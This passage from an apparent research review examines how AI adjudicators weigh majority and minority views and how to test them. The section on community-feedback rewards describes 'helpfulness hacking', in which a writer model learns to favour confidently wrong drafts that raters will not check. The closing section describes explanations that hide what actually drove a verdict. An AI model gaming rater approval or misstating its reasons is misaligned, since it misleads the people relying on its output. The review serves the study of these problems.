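| AggLM, one easy set per two hard | 70.69 | 50.00 | 33.34 | 32.07 |
| AggLM, all easy sets kept | 66.20 | 46.70 | 30.01 | 28.94 |

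With the mixed training set, AggLM beat the vote in all four competitions, by 2.8 to 5.4 percentage points. Some of that gain came from problems where all eight solutions were wrong and AggLM wrote a correct one, not from choosing an outvoted answer. Giving the solution-writing model extra training on the same problems helped much less, so the improvement came mainly from learning to compare solutions.

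AggLM improved most over majority voting when even the most common of the eight answers appeared only a few times. When many of the answers agreed, it did about as well as majority voting. A 14 to 2 split looks more like the second case, so these results are weak evidence that such training would help a heavily outnumbered minority.

The reward also didn't depend on the explanation. In one successful example from Zhao and colleagues' paper, AggLM picked the only correct solution to a puzzle about making change with 1-cent, 10-cent and 25-cent coins, but the reason it gave was wrong. It claimed that leftover amounts such as 7 cents could be made with fewer coins by using 10-cent and 1-cent coins, which is impossible. The saving comes from giving up a 25-cent coin. Making 32 cents takes eight coins if one of them is a 25, but only five if they are three 10s and two 1s. If people consult an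 adjudicator for its reasons, its training would need to reward correct reasons as well as correct verdicts.

### Why training only on dissent fails

AggLM trained only on hard sets scored 46.06 on AIME25, barely above majority voting, and did worse than majority voting on AIME24 and HMMT24. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to sparse rewards. If a model solves a hard set 5% of the time, the chance that all eight of its attempts fail is 0.95<sup>8</sup>, or about 66%. Every attempt then gets the same score, which gives GRPO no training signal.

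Training only on mistaken majorities also doesn't seem to have taught the model to reject the most common answer on sight, as one might expect. At least one of the eight solutions was right 61.38% of the time on AIME25, so a model that always picked an outvoted answer could have scored no more than about 15.5%. But AggLM could rework the mathematics itself. In a dispute where a model can't check the answer, rejecting the majority might be an easier way to earn the reward.

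Keeping all the easy sets caused the opposite problem. The most common answer was then right in 73% of the training examples, so a model could do well by copying it, without learning anything harder. The exact mix mattered less than having both easy and hard sets. Even one easy set for every twenty hard ones raised the AIME25 score to 48.65.

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes a later version of the method in which one model both writes the candidate solutions and combines them. The model always trains on its own latest candidates, so the examples reflect the mistakes it currently makes.

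### Judging the step where two solutions part

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge a narrower task. Its system, AgentAuditor, breaks each AI agent's solution into steps and merges matching steps into a tree that branches where the solutions diverge. At each split, a judge sees the shared steps and the next few steps of each branch, then picks the branch with the better reasoning. In one word problem about pizza, the judge chose the correct minority's branch after rejecting one branch for mixing up quantities from different pizza sizes and another for counting a person, Kate, without support from the problem.

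The judge can see how many agents support each branch, so the researchers trained it not to rely on that number. They collected forks where one branch led to the right answer and another to a wrong one, and trained the judge to prefer the branch that led to the right answer. That branch sometimes had more supporters and sometimes fewer, so the judge couldn't reliably pick it by counting supporters.

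The table shows how often each method was right on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and AMC, when a majority of agents had the right answer and when only a minority did.

| Method | GSM8K, majority right | GSM8K, minority right | AMC, majority right | AMC, minority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| AI judge reading whole solutions | 90% | 7% | 83% | 73% |
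| AI solving the problem again | 77% | 35% | 75% | 4% |
| AgentAuditor | 97% | 65% | 92% | 82% |

AgentAuditor made fewer errors of both kinds than the ordinary AI judge. The AMC figures for correct majorities are based on few problems, since voting solved less than a fifth of that set. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the training, because the main ablation experiment changed how the system searched the tree and processed the text but kept the training.

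### When the majority sets the reward

These methods need an answer key. Test-time reinforcement learning instead treats the model's own most common answer as correct. Suppose a model answers a problem 64 times, giving the same wrong answer 36 times and the right one 28 times. The 36 wrong responses earn a reward and the 28 right ones earn nothing, so the right answer becomes rarer in the next round. Eventually the model may give the wrong answer every time.

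*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracks individual problems through this kind of training. Before training, the models were already reliably right on 44.5% of them. Training made performance worse on 21.6% and taught the models to solve only 0.7% that they had previously failed. Overall accuracy still rose, mostly because the models became more consistent on problems they could already solve.

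The harm was greatest for the weakest model, Llama-3.2-3B. On the MATH-500 benchmark, it got worse on 53.8% of problems, by an average of 63 percentage points. Losses that large should have lowered its overall score, but the score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the exact shares deserve some caution. A stronger model, Qwen3-4B, got worse on only 0.8% of the same problems because its majority answer was usually already right.

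The proposed remedy, minority-preserving sampling, gives a small reward to any losing answer that receives at least a quarter of the votes. It operates only while the winning answer keeps changing from one training step to the next:

training loss = (1 − β) × majority loss + β × minority loss

The majority loss encourages the winning answer, and the minority loss encourages the losing answers that qualify. The weight β grows with how often the winner has recently changed, and falls to zero once the winner is stable. As further safeguards, Lin and colleagues shrink the rewards while the winner is unstable, and sometimes skip training on a problem whose answer was once contested but now dominates.

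| Average score on four benchmarks | Ordinary majority reward | With minority-preserving sampling | With all three safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 24.1% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3% | 44.1% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.6% | 59.5% | 59.7% |

Minority-preserving sampling can't distinguish a correct minority from a mistaken one. It keeps both under consideration a little longer so that the right answer might win later. It also protects only minorities above a certain size, so an answer with two votes out of sixteen (12.5%) would get no protection.

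A similar loop could arise on a forum by accident. If an AI learned from members' votes, and members read its verdicts before voting again, each round would strengthen whichever view was ahead at the start.

### A small classifier that seldom overturns

*Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) left the debating models unchanged and trained a separate program to decide when to overturn their vote. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 1,754 questions from six benchmarks, first alone and then through two rounds of debate. They ended split 2 to 1 on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of those (25.5%).

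The program combines many small decision trees and uses 22 facts about each debate, such as who changed position, who brought new arguments and how often the models endorsed each side's reasoning. Eight of these come from GPT-4o, which assessed the reasoning without being told the right answer. The program estimates the probability that the minority is right and overturns the vote only if that probability exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set for each benchmark to preserve at least 95% of correct majorities.

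| Method | Correct overturns | Wrong overturns | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always side with the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |
| Perfect choice | 175 | 0 | +9.98 |

The gain of 1.71 points is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same questions they reported results on. The best single threshold for all six benchmarks gave a gain of 1.08 points. The table may also understate the AI judge's performance. He and colleagues treat the majority as right whenever the minority was wrong, but both sides can be wrong if a question has more than two possible answers. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower accuracy, so the judge would have broken even if 24 of its 94 wrong overturns had done this.

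He and colleagues attribute the judge's failure to correlated errors. Language models learn from similar text, so a judge is likely to have the same blind spots as the models it judges. Their classifier avoids this by relying mainly on how the models behaved in the debate. Without the eight GPT-4o assessments, it still made 32 correct and 7 wrong overturns.

Much of GPT-4o's problem as a judge seems to have been a lack of caution. It overturned 164 votes, compared with the classifier's 48, and found more of the correct minorities. A judge that shared the majority's mistakes should side with the majority too often, so shared blind spots don't fully explain these results, though they are a plausible reason for the judge to miss a correct minority. The classifier had a threshold tuned to prevent wrongful overturns, while the judge gave only a verdict. A fairer comparison would ask the judge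 for a probability and tune its threshold in the same way.

The classifier can also misclassify a confident minority as correct. In six of the nine cases where it wrongly overturned the majority, the minority behaved much like a correct one, for example by holding its position or offering seemingly independent arguments, as a persistent crank on a forum does.

### Mistakes that models share

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured correlated errors directly by giving nine models from seven developers 1,000 items from a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time,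 while the jury theorem would predict 99.99% for equally accurate independent judges.

In that study, an answer is "right" if it matches the majority of 100 human annotators. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences that most annotators read another way. This doesn't make the models any more independent of one another, but it means the 90.9% measures agreement with people rather than truth.

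*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten AI judges are worth about 3.5 independent ones, and reports that varying the model family or prompt style didn't remove their shared errors. Better models may not solve the problem either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among models that are individually accurate, and among those from the same developer. An AI adjudicator that asks another AI for a second opinion should therefore give it much less weight than a second independent vote.

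Checking a majority answer helps more when the check is prone to different errors from the original vote. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) took majority votes over 16 answers to each of 150 competition problems, using three models. They then had the same model make eight more attempts and overturned the vote only if at least six agreed on a different answer. More reasoning of the same kind improved accuracy by just 0.15 percentage points. Having the model write programs to compute the answer, and running them, improved it by 2.59 points without overturning any correct answer.

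Using a stronger model to correct a weaker one also helped, but the result was no more accurate than the stronger model alone. With corrections from Qwen3-30B, the weakest model's accuracy rose from 69.6% to at most 83.6%, while Qwen3-30B scored 84.2% by itself.

When the vote was wrong, the 16 responses included a correct minority answer only 43% of the time. A correct minority can also be hard to recognise. In *PoTRE* (2026), a model that read all the competing answers recovered 22% to 41% of the correct answers that had been outvoted. Those rates cover only cases where the majority was wrong, so a developer would also need to know how many correct majorities the model overturned.

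### Using community ratings as the reward

Most human disputes have no verified answer to train on. For Community Notes, Li and colleagues proposed using raters' judgements instead, in a method they call reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model first learns from past ratings how different kinds of raters respond to notes. It then predicts how they would rate a new draft and uses those predictions to estimate the draft's score under the bridging formula, which favours approval from people who usually disagree. Training then makes the AI writer more likely to produce drafts with high predicted scores.

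This is an improvement on rewarding simple popularity, but it still rewards approval. Suppose an accurate draft marks one figure as uncertain and has a predicted score of 0.38. A second draft presents a wrong figure with confidence and has a predicted score of 0.42, because few raters will check it. Training would favour the second draft, and would reinforce the same kind of mistake wherever raters tend to miss it.

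Li and colleagues call this risk "helpfulness hacking". They warn that better models could assemble convincing evidence for almost any claim, true or not. They also expect a simple version of the method to produce bland notes that offend nobody. Their suggestions include rewarding drafts that try a new approach, and helping raters by having one AI attack a note while another defends it. Better-informed raters would make the reward more accurate, though the more persuasive AI could mislead them.

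Bridging doesn't protect a correct minority spread across both camps, so the writer would also learn to leave out corrections that most raters on each side reject. X's note writer already uses a model trained on what raters found helpful, but it has separate checks on the evidence. Those checks matter more as the writer gets better at predicting approval.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained to predict which of two papers scientists would cite more. That may be useful for guessing which research other scientists will build on. But if a correct paper is ignored and a mistaken one is widely cited, the training data will label the mistaken one as better. Waiting longer before counting citations would help only if the field had corrected itself by then.

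### What carries over to human threads

AggLM's basic format suits a human thread fairly well. *KARL* (2026) explains that a majority vote works only if a program can group and count the answers, as it can with names or numbers. For open-ended tasks, a model can instead read all the responses and write a single answer. It could do the same with sixteen forum posts, few of which would state their conclusions in the same form.

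The ability to recognise a correct minority may carry over less well to other kinds of dispute. On GSM8K's arithmetic problems, Minority Sentinel overturned the majority in 11 of the 16 cases where a minority was right, and never overturned a correct majority. On CommonsenseQA, where several answers can seem plausible, it overturned the majority in only 3 of the 54 cases where a minority was right, and it also overturned two correct majorities. Many forum disputes are more like CommonsenseQA. A model trained on mathematics might help with a thread about a unit conversion but be much less useful in one about whether a study's sample was representative.

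A training mix that works for mathematics could also give a model the wrong starting odds for other disputes. AggLM's examples had two mistaken majorities for every correct one. On a forum where the majority is right nine times in ten, the odds are 9 to 1 in its favour. Suppose a dissenter there posts an argument that triples the odds in the minority's favour. A model that had learned the training odds would favour the minority by 6 to 1, when it should favour the majority by 3 to 1. AggLM could largely avoid this mistake by checking the mathematics. For disputes that a model can't check, developers could train it to estimate only the strength of the argument, then combine that estimate with odds measured on the forum itself.

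Yang and colleagues could reasonably teach their judge to disregard the number of supporters, because the solutions contained everything it needed. But forum members often know things they don't write down, so an AI that learned to ignore how many of them agree would sometimes overturn a correct majority. Its training should include pairs of threads that differ only in how people reached their opinions. In one, fourteen members might each have tested a recipe, while in the other they all read the same old cookbook. The AI should give the fourteen a lot of weight in the first thread and very little in the second.

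Developers would still need to know who was right, so they could use old disputes that were settled by later evidence, such as a laboratory test, a corrected public record or the result of running a program. The thread about the canning recipe would qualify, because measuring the acidity settles whether the recipe is reliable. A later vote by the same members would not be enough, since it could repeat the original mistake.

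Collections of such cases are prone to bias because people tend to remember and write about the dissenter who turned out to be right, and seldom record the many who were wrong. A developer who gathered only the well-known stories would have something like AggLM's hard-only training set. The collection would also need many little-known threads in which someone made a detailed, confident case against the majority and was mistaken.

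## Testing an AI adjudicator

A developer who trains a model on settled disputes needs to test whether it learned to weigh the reasons or just to favor the larger or more confident side. Overall accuracy can't show which, because in most threads the larger side also has the better argument, so the test has to include threads where the smaller side does.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a crossed test, the developer writes several versions of one dispute. Some keep every argument word for word and change only how many people back each side. Others keep the split at 14 to 2 and make one side's argument stronger or weaker.

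Many experiments change the level of consensus and the quality of the arguments at the same time. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave a model the answers and reasons of five AI advisers, and told between none and all of the advisers to argue for a wrong answer. Most of the models, which are now old, coped with one or two misleading advisers, but their accuracy fell sharply at three. Each additional misleading adviser also replaced an honest argument with a bad one, so the experiment can't show whether the votes or the arguments caused the drop.

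Extra posts also lengthen the prompt, and length alone can affect the result. Hu and Qu found that six neutral reminder lines led small models to abandon 19.7% of their correct answers, nearly twice as many as a single request to double-check did. A tester can keep the length constant by filling the shorter versions with posts about something else, such as jar sizes.

*Echoes of Agreement* (2025) varied argument quality by using a collection of arguments rated for strength. Raters may partly reward persuasiveness, so a safer method is to weaken an argument in a known way, for example by removing its source. The table applies these ideas to the canning thread.

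| Version | What the thread contains | What a good adjudicator does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Fourteen cite long use, two cite tested acidity limits | Says nobody can rely on the recipe |
| Numbers reversed | Two cite long use, fourteen cite the same acidity limits | Gives the same verdict with about the same confidence |
| Weak minority | The two say only that the recipe sounds risky | Is less sure, unless it can find the acidity limits itself, and still suggests adding acid |
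| Independent tests | Each of the fourteen reports a separate, properly run test that found the recipe reliable | Moves a long way towards the fourteen |
| Copied test | All fourteen cite the same test | Counts it as one test |
| Persuasive but wrong minority | Fourteen say to add lemon juice, two object with detailed readings from one garden | Sides with the fourteen and explains why one garden proves little |
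| Order swapped | The original thread, with the two posting first | Gives the same verdict with the same confidence |
| A rule, not a fact | Members vote 14 to 2 to allow untested recipes with a warning label | Reports that the forum now allows them with a label |

A model that knows the official advice on tomatoes could pass several of these versions without reading the thread, so the tester should run them again with an invented fruit. The two versions with favourable tests need an invented fruit anyway, because proper tests of real tomatoes wouldn't all be favourable.

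### Independent and copied opinions

The right answer can reverse when opinions turn out to be copies of one another. If posters are independent and each is right 60% of the time, a 14 to 2 split favours the majority by about 130 to 1. If the fourteen all repeat one person who is no more reliable than the rest, they count as one vote against two, and the odds are 1.5 to 1 for the minority.

The thread has to contain some sign of who copied whom. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no fixed rule that sees only the content of the reports can give the correct probability both when they are copied and when they are independent. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) shows one way to supply this sign. It pairs a copied report with one in which the same author declares a new measurement with the same result.

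*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four older models on false claims about invented people, so the models had almost no evidence besides the reports. The table shows how often each model accepted the claims.

| Judge | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they share one source | Three differently worded reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
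| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

Three copies of one story are worth one report, so the note should have returned Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate to about 64%. The rate was 0% instead, although Gemini looks like the only judge that understood the note. When Metales and colleagues also let it answer "unsure", it accepted 11% of the claims with one report and was unsure about all of those with the note. These results are much more consistent. Forcing a yes-or-no answer can make a model's handling of copies look stranger than it is.

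Real opinions usually fall between independent and copied. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, built such cases so that they could compute the exact probability. Two sources each issued three reports, and each report was right 65% of the time. When all three reports from a source agreed, they were worth 3 independent reports if their correlation was 0, about 1.7 if it was 0.3, 1.3 if it was 0.6, and 1 if they were fully correlated. The formula for the effective number of opinions gives similar values for the two middle cases, 1.9 and 1.4.

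When the prompt stated the correlation and the other parameters, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within 0.001 of the exact probability in nearly all of the 2,976 cases. In a smaller set where the prompt described the level of dependence only in words, they came that close in 32% and 44% of cases, respectively. This drop isn't simply a failure by the models, because the prompt no longer included everything needed for an exact answer. However, a forum thread provides even less of that information.

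Shao and colleagues also told the models to count each source only once. This made both models worse whenever the correlation was below 1, because it discarded real evidence. Claude Haiku 5.5 got worse at correlations of 0 and 0.3 but better at 0.6 and 1. A developer who tested only exact copies would have seen only the instruction's benefits.

### A minority that argues well but is wrong

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, asked 14 AI judges whether answers to questions about images were correct. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers, but only 29.7% when those answers came with a plausible explanation. They also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, which understated how much worse they had become at catching wrong answers.

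A measure from signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime"), separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its general readiness to accept:

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

Here z converts a share to a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 16% becomes about −1. On the averages above, d′ was 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them. Explanations left the judges about as able to distinguish right from wrong, but made them easier to satisfy. Such a judge may need a stricter threshold more than better reasoning.

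A wrong answer picked at random makes the test too easy. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt an error more often when it matches one they already find plausible. A tester could also add a version with an impossible figure, such as a survey in which 130% of jars passed. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), impossible statistics had nearly as much influence as valid ones on questions about marketing and public health.

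### When overturning pays

An adjudicator that sometimes overturns the majority improves accuracy only if it corrects more mistakes than it makes. On split cases, its gain over always following the majority is

gain = m × c − (1 − m) × w

Here m is the share of splits in which the minority is right, c is the share of those splits in which the adjudicator sides with the minority, and w is the share of correct majorities that it overturns. This assumes one of the two sides is right.

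In the debates that He and colleagues studied, the minority was correct in 25.5% of splits. An adjudicator that sides with 60% of those correct minorities fixes the result in 15.3 of every 100 splits. The majority is correct in the other 74.5, so the adjudicator breaks even if it wrongly overturns 15.3/74.5, or about 20.5%, of them.

| Correct majorities wrongly overturned | Change in accuracy on split cases |
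|---|---|
| 15% | +4.1 points |
| 20.5% | 0 |
| 25% | −3.3 points |

GPT-4o, judging the same debates, caught 40% of the correct minorities and wrongly overturned 18.4% of the majorities. To come out ahead at that catch rate, it needed to keep wrongful overturns below 13.7%, so it lost 3.5 points. Its d′ for distinguishing correct minorities from correct majorities was about 0.65, compared with about 1.34 for the small classifier that He and colleagues trained. The classifier was therefore both more discerning and more cautious, although its tuned thresholds inflate its results somewhat.

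The break-even point depends heavily on how often the minority is right. The minority was right in 47% of splits on CommonsenseQA but only 14% on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. An adjudicator that catches 60% of wrong majorities could wrongly overturn up to 53% of correct ones on CommonsenseQA and still improve overall accuracy, but only 9.8% on WinoGrande. On a forum where the majority is right 90% of the time, the limit is 6.7%.

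Small tests can't settle the matter either. A hundred split threads would include about 75 in which the majority is correct. If the adjudicator wrongly overturned 20% of those, the margin of error would be about 9 points either way, so the true effect could easily be a gain or a loss.

So far both errors have counted equally. If a missed minority costs L and a wrongful overturn costs K, overturning pays when the probability that the minority is right exceeds

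K / (K + L)

If both errors are equally bad, that threshold is 50%. If wrongly overturning the majority is three times as bad as missing a correct minority, the threshold rises to 75% and the 20.5% limit falls to about 6.8%. If missing a correct minority is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25%, and even always siding with the minority would do slightly better in these debates than always following the majority.

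The tester has to decide how heavily to weigh each kind of error in each thread. In the original canning thread, the dangerous error is missing that the minority is correct, but when the fourteen recommend lemon juice, it is wrongly overturning the majority. The weights should change only what the AI recommends, not the probabilities it states.

### What each kind of label measures

All these calculations require a label for each thread that records which side was right. The common sources of labels measure different things.

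| Source of the label | What a high score shows | How a good adjudicator could lose marks |
|---|---|---|
| A checkable answer, such as a laboratory result | The AI reaches true verdicts | The check was faulty or answered a narrower question |
| Expert verdicts | The AI agrees with specialists | The specialists share a mistake |
| Wikipedia closers' decisions | The AI can predict how closers apply the site's rules | The closer misread the discussion |
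| Changed minds on Reddit's r/changemyview | The AI can predict what persuades a particular person | A sound argument left the person unmoved |
| Rater approval, as on Community Notes | The AI can predict what raters find helpful | Raters rejected an accurate note |

Consensus labels can't show whether an AI recognises when the consensus is wrong. Suppose the majority is wrong in 25 of 100 split threads, and the tester labels every thread with the majority's answer. An AI that always follows the majority scores 100%, while one that is right every time scores 75%. The high scores on Wikipedia's deletion discussions have a milder version of this problem, since closers nearly always side with the majority.

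Even testers who read the discussion carefully need an answer from outside it to check the result against. In one case in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), three AI agents acting as specialists gave the same wrong answer to a medical question. The audit of their discussion didn't flag the error because none of them had dissented.

Expert panels avoid some of the circularity, but they can make an AI look better than equally accurate experts. Suppose experts answer yes-or-no questions independently and each is right 75% of the time. Any two of them agree 62.5% of the time. An AI with the same accuracy agrees with the majority of a three-person panel 67% of the time, because the panel is more accurate than any one member. A tester who compared 67% with 62.5% would wrongly conclude that the AI had outperformed the experts.

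In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), AI judges scored against pooled human labels often seemed to match or beat people. With a properly matched comparison, people did better overall on all three benchmarks. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found a similar false advantage for AI judges scored against the average of three raters.

A single label also hides cases where more than one answer is reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) recommends letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. In the paper's test on toxic comments, the usual method picked an AI judge that performed 34% worse than the one picked by the paper's method.

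Disputes with checkable answers are the best basis for measuring how often an AI adjudicator overturns a correct consensus or misses a correct minority view. But they may be easier to judge than other disputes, so a good score on them doesn't guarantee good judgment elsewhere.

### Disputes with no right answer

Even when nobody can say which side is right, a tester can check whether the AI declares a winner without grounds. For *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) used ten datasets to collect questions on which people disagree. Where they had people's answers, they generally kept only questions on which no answer had more than 70% support.

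Five models answered the questions directly, with a neutral option available. They also judged short written cases for each side, either by comparing the two or by scoring each separately out of ten. Finally, two copies of a model debated and a third picked a winner or declared a tie. The table shows how often GPT-4o stayed neutral, which for a judge means a tie.

| Kind of question | Answering directly | Comparing two cases | Scoring each case | Judging a debate |
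|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal taste | 97% | 22% | 19% | 63% |
| Public controversies | 94% | 18% | 23% | 28% |
| Unsolved questions | 80% | 2% | 18% | 27% |
| Moral dilemmas | 84% | 39% | 34% | 30% |

An AI that gives balanced answers in conversation may still pick a side when asked to judge a dispute. Its verdicts may also depend heavily on whether the prompt offers a neutral option. On questions with conflicting evidence online, GPT-4o was neutral 85% of the time when the prompt offered that option and 31% when it didn't.

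Ties are an imperfect measure of neutrality, though. The judges had to consider qualities such as helpfulness and depth, so they may have chosen one case only because it was better written. A tie can be just as uninformative. When Radharapu and colleagues replaced the written cases with one-word answers, GPT-4o scored both sides equally on 97% of a set of everyday moral questions, mainly because it gave almost every answer the lowest score for being so short.

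Neutrality isn't always right, either. "Are there parallel universes?" presumably has an answer that nobody knows yet, unlike a question of taste. The collection also asks whether Adam and Eve were real historical figures, and the researchers acknowledge that people may dispute whether such questions belong there. Rewarding neutrality on every heated subject would encourage false balance, so a test should include some heated questions on which the evidence is clear.

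Consistency is easier to score. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* used 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had split. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the model. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning did worst, though it had seemed the hardest to persuade when given both sides. When given only an argument against its earlier choice, it switched 82% of the time. It probably seemed firm because it couldn't tell the competing arguments apart.

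Judges who disagree about the winner may still agree about much of the case. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), 21 AI judges compared a set of contested pairs and agreed on the overall winner only 49.8% of the time, but on specific attributes 84.3% of the time. They agreed less on some of the most important attributes, such as factual accuracy. For a dispute with no right answer, a tester can grade the AI on whether it correctly described each side's reasons and how opinion was split, and not on which winner it chose.

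### Scoring doubt, confidence and reasons

An adjudicator should be able to say that it can't tell. A simple scoring rule gives 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for abstaining and −k for a wrong verdict. An AI with probability p of being right scores p − k(1 − p) points on average by answering, so it should answer only if p is above k/(k + 1). With k = 3, that means being more than 75% sure.

The penalty for wrong answers can determine which AI scores higher. Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses k points, and "can't tell" scores zero. One AI answers all 100 threads and gets 80 right, while a more cautious one answers only 50 and gets 45 right. With k = 3, the cautious AI scores 30 and the other scores 20. With k = 1, the cautious AI scores 40 and the other scores 60. The tester should set k according to how much harm an error would do, and also report how many threads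 each AI left for someone else to decide. The test should include some threads for which "can't tell" is the best answer, such as those that don't show whether the posters copied one another.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of an AI's stated confidence. It is the squared difference between the probability the AI gave a claim and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. An AI that gives the minority an 80% chance of being right scores 0.04 if the minority is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. On average, an AI does best by stating the probability it actually believes.

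A useful adjudicator has to score better than one that ignores the thread. If the minority is right in 25.5% of splits, an AI that always says "25.5%" gets an average Brier score of 0.19, where lower is better, compared with 0.25 for always saying "50%". Shao and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's Brier scores on the same cases with and without a new instruction. This estimates whether the instruction moved the model towards the best available answer, even if nobody can compute that answer.

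Graders should mark an AI's reasons separately from its verdict, because it can reach the right verdict by luck or describe the evidence well and then ignore it. In another case from *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, a radiology agent correctly reported that the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain, were enlarged, but two other agents called them normal. The AI making the final decision acknowledged that imaging expertise was relevant, then chose the wrong answer because two of the three agents supported it. A grader could credit it for noticing the relevant expertise but not for how it decided.

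That AI's explanation at least mentioned the count. Hu and Qu found that models' explanations rarely mentioned the pressure that had changed their answers. A tester can check an explanation against the other versions of the thread. Suppose an AI attributes its verdict on the invented fruit to the acidity limits. If the verdict stays the same when the tester deletes the limits, but changes when the tester swaps the number of people on each side, the AI relied on the count and its explanation should get no marks.
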